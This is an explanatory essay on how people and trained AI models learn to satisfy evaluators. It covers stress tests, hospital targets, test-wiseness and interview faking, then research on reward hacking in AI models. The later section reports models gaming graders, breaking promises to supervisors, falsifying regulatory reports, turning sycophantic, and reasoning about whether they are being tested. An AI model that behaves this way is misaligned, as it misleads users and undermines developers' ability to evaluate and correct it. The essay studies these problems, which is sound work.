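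The case for publication is partly about fairness. An error in a secret model can cost a bank billions of dollars, and the bank has no way to find it. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of a meaningful appeal, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. Banking groups had sued in December 2024, arguing that the secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they also argued that outsiders could improve the models and that needless swings in capital requirements made credit scarcer and more expensive. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) adds that banks could plan better if they understood how much capital each line of business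 would require. Supporters respond to the worry about gaming by saying that examiners can watch for it, according to Hintze (2026).

The proposals addressed one kind of gaming directly by moving the date of the balance sheet used in the test from 31 December to 30 September. A bank cannot rearrange its September balance sheet to suit a scenario it first sees afterwards. But a weakness in the model may last for years, which gives a bank time to prepare to exploit it.

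The Federal Reserve published its stress-test models for comment in October 2025. In February 2026 it left the banks' existing capital buffers in place while it considered changes to the models. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*. He called the buffers outdated and objected to model changes that had made the 2026 test milder. In the June results, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The smaller fall could be due to safer banks, a milder test or banks that were better prepared for it.

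On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized the changes by a vote of six to one, with Barr against. It will now seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models, according to American Banker's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). From 2028, it will use the average of two years' results to set the buffer for each bank that takes the test every year. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings without materially changing the overall amount of capital, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Averaging delays the response to new risk, since a bank that suddenly takes on more risk will see only half the effect in its first buffer.

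The dispute is therefore now about what publication will do, rather than whether to publish. One could test for gaming by checking whether banks shift towards loans on which the published model predicts unusually low losses, and whether those loans then lose more than predicted. A fall in required capital would not settle the dispute, because either gaming or better models could cause it.

### Waiting times in the English health service

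England's hospital targets in the early 2000s had the same weakness as the one-day-in-six air monitors. In March 2003 the government judged emergency departments on their waiting times in a single week, which the hospitals knew in advance. A survey by the British Medical Association found that about two-thirds of departments made temporary arrangements for that week, such as hiring agency staff, working double shifts or cancelling routine operations. Emergency patients did wait less that week, but some patients whose operations were cancelled waited longer.

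Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) describe records with a large cluster of arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some of their times. Services also had some discretion over which calls to count, and the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

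Bevan and Hood wanted less predictable measurement and more thorough checks of the data, and the announced week is a clear argument for the first. If the week were chosen at random, a hospital would have to staff its emergency department properly all year or risk being measured while understaffed. This is a sensible inference from how the hospitals behaved, but England did not test it by giving some hospitals a known week and others a random one.

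A surprise week would also have done nothing about the altered ambulance times. To catch those, someone outside the service would have to compare its log with records its staff could not edit, such as the telephone company's time for the call and a satellite tracker's time for the arrival.

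## Is there a general skill of satisfying evaluators?

The studies of audits, exams and inspections could only infer a general skill of satisfying evaluators, and their results also had other explanations. Psychologists have tried to measure parts of this skill directly by testing whether people can answer questions on subjects they do not know, guess what an interviewer is scoring, or fake a suitable personality. People who do well on one of these tests also do well on another to some extent, but the ability overlaps with intelligence and perhaps with being good at a job.

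### Right answers without the subject

Suppose an exam includes a question about the usual starting dose of a drug that does not exist. The options are 10 mg by mouth, 20 mg by mouth, 20 mg by injection and 40 mg by mouth. Nobody can know the answer, but an experienced candidate would choose 20 mg by mouth. Question writers often invent wrong answers by changing one part of the right one, and each of the other options differs from 20 mg by mouth in either dose or route, but not both.

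Psychologists call this skill test-wiseness. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the situation, to get a high score, according to *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes a multiple-choice test of six test-taking tricks, including picking the longest option and finding the answer to one question in the wording of another. On each of its two 24-question versions, 39 new medical students averaged about 65%. If each question had four options, blind guessing would have averaged about 25%. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.68, so students who spotted more clues in one version tended to spot more in the other.

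This shows that test-wiseness carries over to new questions of the same type, but not that the same students would impress an oral examiner or an inspector.

### What a coaching course adds

Research on coaching for the SAT, an American university admission test, shows how much candidates can gain from a short course. Each section is scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of about 100 points. Courses usually combine revision, practice questions and test-taking strategy, so any gain includes some real learning.

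In 1990 Betsy Jane Becker combined 70 estimates in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, and found that coaching added about 30 points per section. Briggs re-examined her work in *Meta-Analysis* (2005). In the studies that assigned students to coaching at random, the median gain was 12 points in mathematics and 14 in the verbal section. Becker's statistical model suggested that these studies would have found larger effects if they had otherwise resembled the rest. But when Briggs used the model to predict 24 later results, its typical error was about as large as most of the effects. Courses in the randomised studies were on average less than half as long, which might explain some of the difference, but within those studies longer courses did little better than shorter ones.

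Larger surveys also found modest effects. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used a national sample of more than 4,000 candidates, about 500 of whom had taken a course. It put the effect in mathematics at 13 to 18 points, according to *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*. In another national survey, Briggs estimated 10 to 28 points in mathematics and 3 to 20 in the verbal section. A gain of 15 points would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

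A coached student's raw gain is usually larger than this, but misleading, because scores can rise on a second attempt without any course and students who pay for coaching may differ from those who don't. Good studies subtract the gain of similar students who had no coaching. This also removes what students learn by sitting the test again, which is itself a way to become test-wise.

So the small effects do not prove that test-wiseness is unimportant. American teenagers have taken multiple-choice tests for years before they pay for a course, and may already know most of the tricks. To estimate *g*, the return to presentation in the ten-hour example, we would also need to know how many points the same hours of ordinary study would have added.

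Coaching may not even help with every part of a test. Briggs summarised a small, mostly unpublished body of research on the ACT, another admission test. Preparation raised English scores by about 0.1 standard deviations but lowered reading scores by 0.12 to 0.14. A technique that worked on any test should have raised both.

### Guessing what the interviewer wants

Employers often do not tell candidates which qualities are being scored. Suppose an interviewer asks candidates what they would do about a colleague who opposes their plan. One who thinks the question tests leadership will describe winning the argument, while one who thinks it tests cooperation will describe a compromise. The two might behave identically at work, but the one who guesses correctly will probably get the higher mark. Psychologists call skill at such guesses the "ability to identify criteria".

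*Candidates' ability to identify criteria in nontransparent selection procedures* (König, Melchers and colleagues, 2007) tested whether this ability carries over from one kind of assessment to another. The 95 participants were students and recent graduates who had paid a small fee for two days of training in job applications. Each had an interview with 24 set questions and went through an assessment centre, which imitated work through two group discussions and a pile of office paperwork. Assessors scored planning, leadership and cooperation in both the interview and the exercises, but nobody told the candidates this.

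After each part, candidates wrote down what they thought it had measured. At the end they received a list of six qualities, three of them decoys, and rated from 1 to 4 how well each of their guesses matched a quality on the list. The researchers used the highest rating for a match with the correct quality, or zero if the candidate had missed it.

Candidates who guessed well in the interview also tended to guess well in the exercises, with a correlation of 0.40. Imprecise measures make a correlation look weaker than it is, so König and colleagues divided it by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, 0.78 and 0.59:

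0.40 / √(0.78 × 0.59) ≈ 0.59

Guessing well in one setting also predicted success in the other, where different people did the scoring. The accuracy of guesses in the interview correlated at 0.34 with performance in the exercises, and accuracy in the exercises correlated at 0.29 with performance in the interview. Both correlations remained after the researchers controlled for verbal and figural reasoning.

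Candidates' marks in the interview and the exercises correlated at 0.38, which fell to 0.25 once König and colleagues controlled for the ability to identify criteria. Controlling for intelligence made much less difference. The two sets of evaluators apparently agreed partly because both gave higher marks to candidates who had worked out what they wanted.

This is fairly direct evidence of a skill that works on more than one evaluator, but both settings scored the same three qualities for the same imaginary job, and the job advertisement hinted at all three. A candidate who noticed the hint about cooperation could have used it in both settings. A stricter test would change the qualities as well as the format. The candidates also judged how well their own guesses matched the list, although later studies used trained raters.

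Candidates who correctly guess what evaluators are scoring might get high marks only because capable people are good at both guessing the criteria and meeting them. Some experiments avoid this problem by telling a random group of candidates what the evaluators will score. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) describes an interview experiment in which candidates did better if they were told before each question which quality it assessed. Several other experiments found no difference, perhaps because they had few participants or gave weaker hints. Knowing the criteria can therefore raise a mark, at least when the information is specific.

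### Reading the boss and doing the job

Managers and customers, like interviewers, often do not say exactly what they want, so an employee who can work it out may do the job better. In a study that Kleinmann and colleagues review, the ability to identify criteria in an assessment centre correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of people's work, slightly higher than the 0.21 for the assessment centre's own marks.

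Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2015), in *Why do Situational Interviews Predict Job Performance?*, found much the same with interviews. They gave 97 people with current or very recent jobs, many of them part-time, a practice interview for a management traineeship. The candidates answered six questions about what they would do in imaginary situations. They also guessed what each question measured, and trained raters later marked their guesses. The candidates' real supervisors rated their work without seeing the interview results. The marks for guessing had a correlation of 0.29 with the supervisors' ratings, compared with 0.24 for the interview itself. With so few people, the true correlation for guessing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.46.

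These results make it hard to separate the skill of satisfying evaluators from real competence. A nurse who notices what a frightened patient is not saying uses much the same ability as a candidate who notices what an interviewer is looking for. A nursing exam that rewarded this ability would be measuring part of the job, so removing its influence would make the exam worse.

In other jobs, workers have to please someone other than the people their work should protect. The auditors in Gujarat knew well what the factories wanted to see, but the public needed accurate pollution readings. So whether skill at reading evaluators counts as competence depends on whose wishes the job is meant to serve.

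Supervisors are also evaluators, so their ratings cannot show how much of the skill is competence. Someone who can tell what an interviewer wants may do better work, or may be better at showing a manager what the manager wants to see. Ingold and colleagues suggest that people with this ability might also present themselves well on the job. A count of errors or returned goods would be a better second measurement because it depends less on anyone's impression of the employee.

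Selection researchers nevertheless treat the ability as useful, and this affects their advice about secrecy. In an experiment described by Kleinmann and colleagues, performance in an assessment centre with hidden criteria correlated 0.62 with performance in a second centre, compared with 0.34 when the first centre published its criteria. But the second centre also hid its criteria, so candidates who guessed well had an advantage in both hidden-criteria centres.

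They also cite a study of a flight simulation in which observers rated how directive people were. When the criteria were hidden, the ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with people's own reports of how directive they were in the cockpit a year later. When the criteria were known, the correlation was about zero. People who know they should give orders may all do so for an hour, which reveals nothing about how they usually fly, just as an announced inspection reveals little about an ordinary week. Guessing may therefore not be the main reason for this result.

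Ingold and colleagues concluded that employers should keep their criteria hidden. In the economic models, hiding the questions or the weights pushes people to cover more of the work. In an interview, hiding the criteria also gives an advantage to whoever can guess them. König and colleagues warned that it would be unfair for a recruiter to explain the company's values at one college's job fair but not at another's, because students at the first college would have less to guess.

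### Faking a personality

König and colleagues point out that a candidate who correctly guesses that a question is about cooperation can still answer honestly, by choosing a true story about cooperating. Faking begins when the candidate distorts the story or makes one up. *Tell me sweet little lies* (Buehl, Melchers and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that more than 90% of undergraduate job candidates do at least some faking in interviews.

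Personality questionnaires make faking easier to measure, because researchers can work out the best false answers in advance. In *The “g” in Faking* (the "g" stands for general intelligence), Geiger and colleagues (2018) asked 210 people to imagine applying for three dream jobs, as a pilot, a tour guide and a television or radio announcer, and to fill in two questionnaires for each with the aim of getting hired. The ideal answers came from a database in which people who do these jobs rate how important various traits are. Claiming to be perfect in every way scored badly, because no job needs every trait equally.

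Each set of answers in the study got two scores. "Shape" measured whether the ratings followed the right pattern across traits, and "elevation" measured how far their average was from the ideal average. If the ideal ratings on three traits are 4, 3 and 2, someone who answers 5, 4 and 3 has a perfect shape but averages one point too high. Someone who answers 2, 3 and 4 has the right average, but the pattern is reversed.

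People who got the shape right for one job tended to get it right for the others, and the same was true of elevation, but both tendencies were weak and the measures were unreliable. The two scores were not clearly linked, so the study found little sign of a single ability behind both. Elevation was almost unrelated to the mental abilities in the study. General knowledge, general mental ability and skill at recognising emotions in faces together accounted for 39% of the differences in how well people got the shape right. General knowledge mattered most, probably because a faker has to know what a tour guide should be like.

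*The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* (Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm, 2021) extended this to people who want to look worse than they are. Its 134 participants were asked to fake suitability for three jobs, and to fake depression and another psychological disorder to get sick leave or early retirement. A general ability across all five tasks explained the results well only when the model also included a separate factor for the two disorders, which may just have reflected a different scoring method. The general ability correlated 0.54 with general mental ability and 0.58 with recognising emotions. Controlling for general mental ability reduced the link with recognising emotions to 0.28.

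Faking ability therefore seems to be partly general, but a large part of it is intelligence and knowledge that people also use for honest work. *The “g” in Faking* suggests that this could be why faked questionnaires still help to predict who will do a job well, but it does not test this. The two studies measured only how well people can fake when a researcher asks them to. Whether they would fake to get a real job also depends on their integrity.

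### Paul Graham's lesson

Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor and adviser Y Combinator, argues in *The Lesson to Unlearn* (2019) that school does more harm by teaching people to "hack" tests than by wasting their time. In his example, a student with two days left before a medieval history exam would learn more from the best books but get a better grade by reading the lecture notes and old exam papers. Graham thinks that after years of such choices, people assume every challenge has a trick to it.

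Graham says he noticed this in the young founders he advised, who would ask him for the trick to raising money. He told them to build a company worth investing in by making a product that people wanted. They agreed, then asked him to introduce them to someone influential and reminded him that they wanted to launch on a Tuesday to get the most attention. Some took years to accept his advice. He concluded that their schooling had trained them to look for a test to beat even where good work would have served them better.

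Research on score inflation and test-wiseness supports the first part of Graham's argument, because it shows that students can raise their marks without learning correspondingly more of the subject. But he also calls university admission extremely easy to hack, and the coaching studies do not support that for the SAT, where a commercial course adds perhaps 10 or 20 points to a section. His criticism fits the rest of the admissions process better, since he thinks admissions officers largely choose the applicants they like.

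It is harder to test whether people carry such habits into new settings. König and colleagues found that people who can work out what one evaluator wants can often do the same with another. Graham's founders were not good at this. Investors wanted growth, and the founders guessed that they wanted publicity. The founders habitually looked for the trick but had little ability to identify the criteria, so Graham's stories and the psychological studies may be about different things. A school could teach everyone to look for the trick while leaving some people much better than others at identifying the criteria.

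Graham's evidence that school caused the habit is weak. He saw only people who wanted to start companies, and did not compare them with people who had left school early or had faced different kinds of exam. Young founders may also ask for tricks just because they are new to business. Hoffman argues in *Approval Extraction Advertised as Production* that the theory must be missing something, because Graham went on to create Y Combinator, which Hoffman regards as an extreme example of the same contest for approval. Graham admits in his essay that the people who choose start-ups for Y Combinator resemble admissions officers, but argues that they differ because they usually find out within a year or two whether they chose badly.

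In a note, Graham blames much of the problem on giving the same test to large numbers of students. He suggests that a student could prepare for a long conversation with the professor by reading good books. A professor who asks follow-up questions would expose someone who had memorised only three causes of a schism. But a conversation also lets the student watch the professor's reactions and work out what will please them, the kind of skill the interview studies measured.

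### Does variety build the skill?

None of these studies followed people over time to see whether meeting more varied evaluators made them better at satisfying the next one. They measured the skill once, usually in one or two hundred people. Kleinmann and colleagues asked whether experience of selection procedures improves people's ability to identify criteria, or whether they also need feedback on their guesses. Ingold and colleagues later wrote that researchers still needed to find out whether the ability is stable or changes with experience.

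A direct test would randomly assign students to one examiner for a whole year or a different one each month, with the same teaching for everyone. At the end, every student would face an unfamiliar examiner with new criteria and write down what they thought the examiner was scoring. They would also do a practical task that showed what they had learned. If the students with many examiners guessed the criteria better but did no better on the task, variety would have trained the skill of satisfying evaluators. Better task results without better guesses would mean that variety had encouraged learning. The researchers would also need to vary how much the examiners explained their marks, because students who never find out why they lost marks may learn little about examiners, however many they meet.

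Researchers could run a cheaper study by asking job candidates how many selection procedures they had been through and comparing the answers with their skill at identifying criteria. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because people who keep failing interviews go to more of them.

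## What AI models learn from many graders

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the model slightly to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. After thousands of these steps, the model habitually does whatever earned high scores, whether that was good work or something the grader mistook for it. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised the share of answers that the grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

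Large training runs usually involve many graders. Automated tests may check code, mathematical answers may be compared with known solutions, and other models, known as judges, may mark essays against a list of criteria. As with human examiners, changing the grader should discourage tricks that work on only one. But a habit of working out what the current grader rewards would raise scores with all of them, and training could strengthen that habit with each new grader.

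In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that even harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task. There is some evidence that gaming spreads to other behavior. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game coding tests and found that it also became 22.5% more sycophantic (readier to agree with users who were wrong), although it had not been rewarded for that. The model may have learned to work out what graders reward, or just a more general preference for looking right over being right.

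### A race between two habits

*Physics of RL* puts the argument into a simple mathematical model. Training takes place in a number of environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring. In each environment the AI's expected reward is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

where *p* is the chance that it approaches a task by thinking about how to get a high reward, *s* is its average reward when it does so, and *l* is its average reward when it doesn't. The last of these is the "local skill", made up of habits that suit one environment. Training pushes all three numbers in whatever direction raises the expected reward. With each number on a scale that keeps it between 0 and 1, the push on *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*) and the push on *l* to (1 − *p*)*l*(1 − *l*).

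Suppose the AI thinks about reward in only 1% of its attempts, and doing so earns 0.6 instead of 0.4. The push towards reward-seeking is then about 0.002, while the push towards local skill is about 0.24, 120 times as strong. Local skill soon earns more than 0.6, and from then on training discourages reward-seeking.

Suppose there are a hundred such environments, and reward-seeking learned in one carries over completely to the others, while local skill does not carry over. The hundred small pushes towards reward-seeking add up to 0.2, nearly as much as the 0.24 that local skill still gets in each environment. The AI also gets better at reward-seeking in every environment at once, so reward-seeking can keep its early advantage long enough to take over.

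The "critical diversity" is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It is higher when the AI starts out less inclined to seek reward, and each tenfold drop in that initial tendency multiplies it by roughly the same factor. The specific numbers mean little because they depend on the assumed starting conditions.

The model assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as the direct skills. It also assumes that every attempt is one of two kinds, that transfers between environments add up without interfering, and that neither kind of skill helps the other. A real AI model could also learn to score well without representing the idea of reward, in the extreme case by memorising a good action for every situation it met.

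But ordinary reasoning ability transfers too. Arithmetic is useful in accounting, physics and programming, and it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. If local skill transferred as completely as reward-seeking does in the example, its push would also grow a hundredfold, and the ratio between the two would return to 120 to 1. The ten-hour exam example made this more favourable assumption, so adding examiners did not change the balance between learning and presentation. In *Physics of RL*, variety favours reward-seeking largely because honest skill is local.

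Reward-seeking may also depend on ordinary skill, since an AI that has worked out that the grader rewards correct programs still has to write one. Thinking about the grader could then be a waste of effort, or it could become more useful with each ordinary skill the AI learns. If graders are complicated and tasks are realistic, guessing what earns points may be so unreliable that doing what the user wants is the easiest way to score well.

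The AI's initial behavior matters as well as the variety of environments. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the strategy that training settles on can depend on which ones the AI happens to try first. Developers might therefore reduce reward-seeking by making it rarer before reinforcement learning begins, even if they can't limit the number of environments. Nobody has yet measured how well each habit transfers in actual training, so we can't say whether real training runs are above or below the critical diversity.

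### Other goals that would pay everywhere

Goals other than a high score could also be useful under every grader. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen points out that an AI might want each of its actions to be followed by reward, or want developers to deploy it. He calls AIs with such goals fitness-seekers, because they aim at whatever makes training and developers keep their behaviour. Training might favour these goals because they are simple, and because they apply in all contexts and so are reinforced more often than a habit suited to one task.

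Developers would notice some of these goals more easily than others. Suppose a developer honestly offers an AI control over its own reward inside a sealed test. An AI that wants a high score now would in theory accept if it believed the offer, which would reveal the problem. An AI that wants to be deployed would decline, because accepting could prevent its deployment. If developers then trained against the AIs that accepted, they could end up with one that is harder to detect. A new grader that catches reward-seeking could have the same effect.

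Mallen says it is "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise. A patchwork of narrower motives can earn just as much reward, and some training methods may let an AI with good motives score about as well as one that pursues the score itself.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about the grader.

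For each belief, the researchers had a language model write about 4,600 fictional documents, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts. One set described a world in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. A second set reversed the two preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

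The measure of reward-seeking was a difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The two parties' preferences must conflict, because in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so a model could follow the grader's taste in order to satisfy the user.

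The researchers applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of training, using three choices of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these rivals against each other.

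The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one world the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other it was the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
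|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did, so it was not simply more dishonest. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a larger effect on the late checkpoint. Before this extra training, it already broke its promise in nearly 87% of attempts, so the documents about a grader who wanted results hardly changed its behaviour. The difference came from the documents about a grader who wanted honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because both repeatedly mentioned honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

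*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers picked out this example, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

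To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the gap correctly identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training by Redwood Research. The average gap on a coding-style choice was 86 points in one model, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

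The o3 results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints had not been safety-trained, so they were not the publicly used model. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, but the researchers examined this and other explanations and did not think they accounted for the trend.

Højmark and colleagues also did not vary the number of graders, so their experiment cannot show whether the grader gap grew because training went on for longer, because it rewarded gaming, or because it covered many environments. The researchers argue that adding more varied situations may not remove reward-seeking, because an AI that correctly predicts each grader will score as well as one with the right motives. This is a reason to doubt that variety would fix the problem, but it is not evidence that variety caused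 it.

### When models think about their graders

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, so researchers can search those thoughts for references to grading. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, written for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same stretch of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the scenario a task describes. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code, whether or not it then cheats.

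Metagaming became more common in tests of ability and in tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the general increase, since metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length. Metagaming also depended on incentives. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being in a test when a high score on a quiz would stop developers from deploying it, but not when a low score would.

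The released version of o3, which had been through alignment training, still metagamed in some tests. In one impossible coding task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with regulatory reports, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started acting well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. They stress that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm". In one test where metagaming became more common, there was no significant net change in misbehaviour.

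One published criticism of this reading is that any capable reader considers who wrote a text and why. Noticing that a scenario looks artificial is therefore a sign of intelligence, and the model has no way to know which thoughts the scenario's author regards as outside the story. According to the same criticism, flexible pursuit of reward also differs from habits left over from training. A model may overstate its success because this once earned points, and keep doing so for a user who has made it clear that they hate it, whereas a model trying to please whoever judged it would stop.

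The experiment with opposite beliefs partly answers this objection, because it measured what models did rather than what they wrote, and their behaviour changed with their beliefs about the grader. But it does not show that every bad habit is a form of reward-seeking. The same model could act on reflex in everyday use and pursue the score in tasks that resemble its training.

### Several graders at once

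AI models can learn to game a particular evaluator during training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems in more varied ways, with a second model as the judge. After training, that judge gave the model's answers higher scores for variety than an outside judge did. For models that had never trained against the first judge, the outside judge gave the higher scores. The trained model had learned what raised one judge's scores without finding more ways to solve problems.

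Combining several graders should reduce this kind of gaming, because a trick has to work on most of them to get a high score. Beigi and colleagues compared using one reward model, a grader that learns from human choices between pairs of answers, with averaging several independently trained ones. With one reward model, sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. With several, it rose to 49.8%, so averaging prevented about half of the increase. Gaming on coding tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with one reward model and to 40.6% with several, so averaging prevented just under a third of the increase. However, the helpfulness score was lower with several reward models (66.9) than with one (79.2).

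Rentschler and Roberts (2026) got a more discouraging result in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a model on school mathematics and asked an evaluator whether each answer was correct, without giving the evaluator the solution. At first, accuracy and reward rose together. In a much longer run, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned formulaic reasoning that made wrong answers sound right. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found patterns that most of the evaluators endorsed.

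In this experiment, giving the evaluator the true answer in just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse and helped more than adding three extra opinions.

Extra graders help less when they make the same mistakes, and Yue and Vance (2026) show in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* how closely those mistakes can match. In 814 training runs, small models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. During training, one strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. The model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, even though it had answered all of them correctly before training.

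When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. Training had changed whether the model answered much more than whether it could answer correctly.

Yue and Vance then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the two models they trained refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of three others did too in 76% to 88% of cases. Judges' mistakes about single answers mattered much less. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer in training, only about 9% of the effect appeared on new questions. The models therefore learned far more from errors that covered a whole category, which were also the kind the judges shared, than from isolated errors.

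### Changing what counts at every step

Averaging graders' scores or taking a vote keeps the scoring rule fixed throughout training. Changing graders varies the rule, but if training picks one of four graders at random at each step, an answer still earns on average what it would have earned from the mean of all four. Random choice therefore discourages gaming more than averaging does only if the noise it adds makes gaming harder to learn.

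In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this. A judge marked a model's answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, and each answer's score was the weighted share of criteria it met. At each training step, the researchers removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the score. As a second measurement, a stronger judge not used in training marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps.

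With the full list of criteria, the training judge's score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked and begun to fall. Randomly omitting criteria slowed the fall. On scientific questions, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full list and 16.4 with half the criteria omitted at each step. Over the last third of training, its score from the stronger judge averaged 57.4 with omission and 50.4 with the full list. On medical questions the gain was at most 3 points. The peaks were about as high with omission as without it, so the method mainly reduced the loss of quality from longer training.

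An example shows why noise might help. Suppose two answers each lead the rest by 4 points on the full list of criteria. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four. If every criterion has an even chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first leads by either 4 points or nothing, while the second usually leads by between 1 and 3. Training therefore gets a steadier signal in favour of the second answer, which is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

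The same reasoning suggests that random omission would do little to discourage a polished style that satisfies many criteria at once, because such a style would look just like the second answer. Yang and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when two criteria on a list were nearly the same. If one criterion is good organisation and another is clear structure, a tidy template still earns credit under the second when the first is left out. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better.

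This experiment is the most direct test of variety among these, but it varied the questions and not the examiner. The same judge marked every answer in training, so the model could still learn what that judge generally overrated, which may be why quality kept falling. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered everything that mattered.

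None of these researchers trained otherwise identical models against one, ten and a hundred different graders and then measured reward-seeking. They could measure it by giving each model the two sets of opposite documents and having experts independently check its work. If the grader gap grew with the number of graders, that would directly support the argument that variety encourages reward-seeking. If the quality of the work improved and the gap stayed the same, variety would have encouraged honest skill.

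### Whether good behaviour transfers too

In the toy model, reward-seeking can spread between environments but good work cannot. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behaviour can spread too. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering, that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of one OpenAI model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

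The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations, which many independent teams had designed with different grading procedures. The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30, and three showed a significant decline. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of gaming in code.

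So narrow training can be enough to make good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar graders. But a model that recognised tests of good behaviour and tailored its answers to each grader could get the same scores. That would not as easily explain why, when the researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the one with the beneficial training kept more of its good behaviour on other tests. A model that only tailored its answers to its latest grader would presumably have changed as readily as the other one, though Jagadeesh and colleagues say they have not yet isolated the cause.

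## Where the comparison between people and trained models holds and fails

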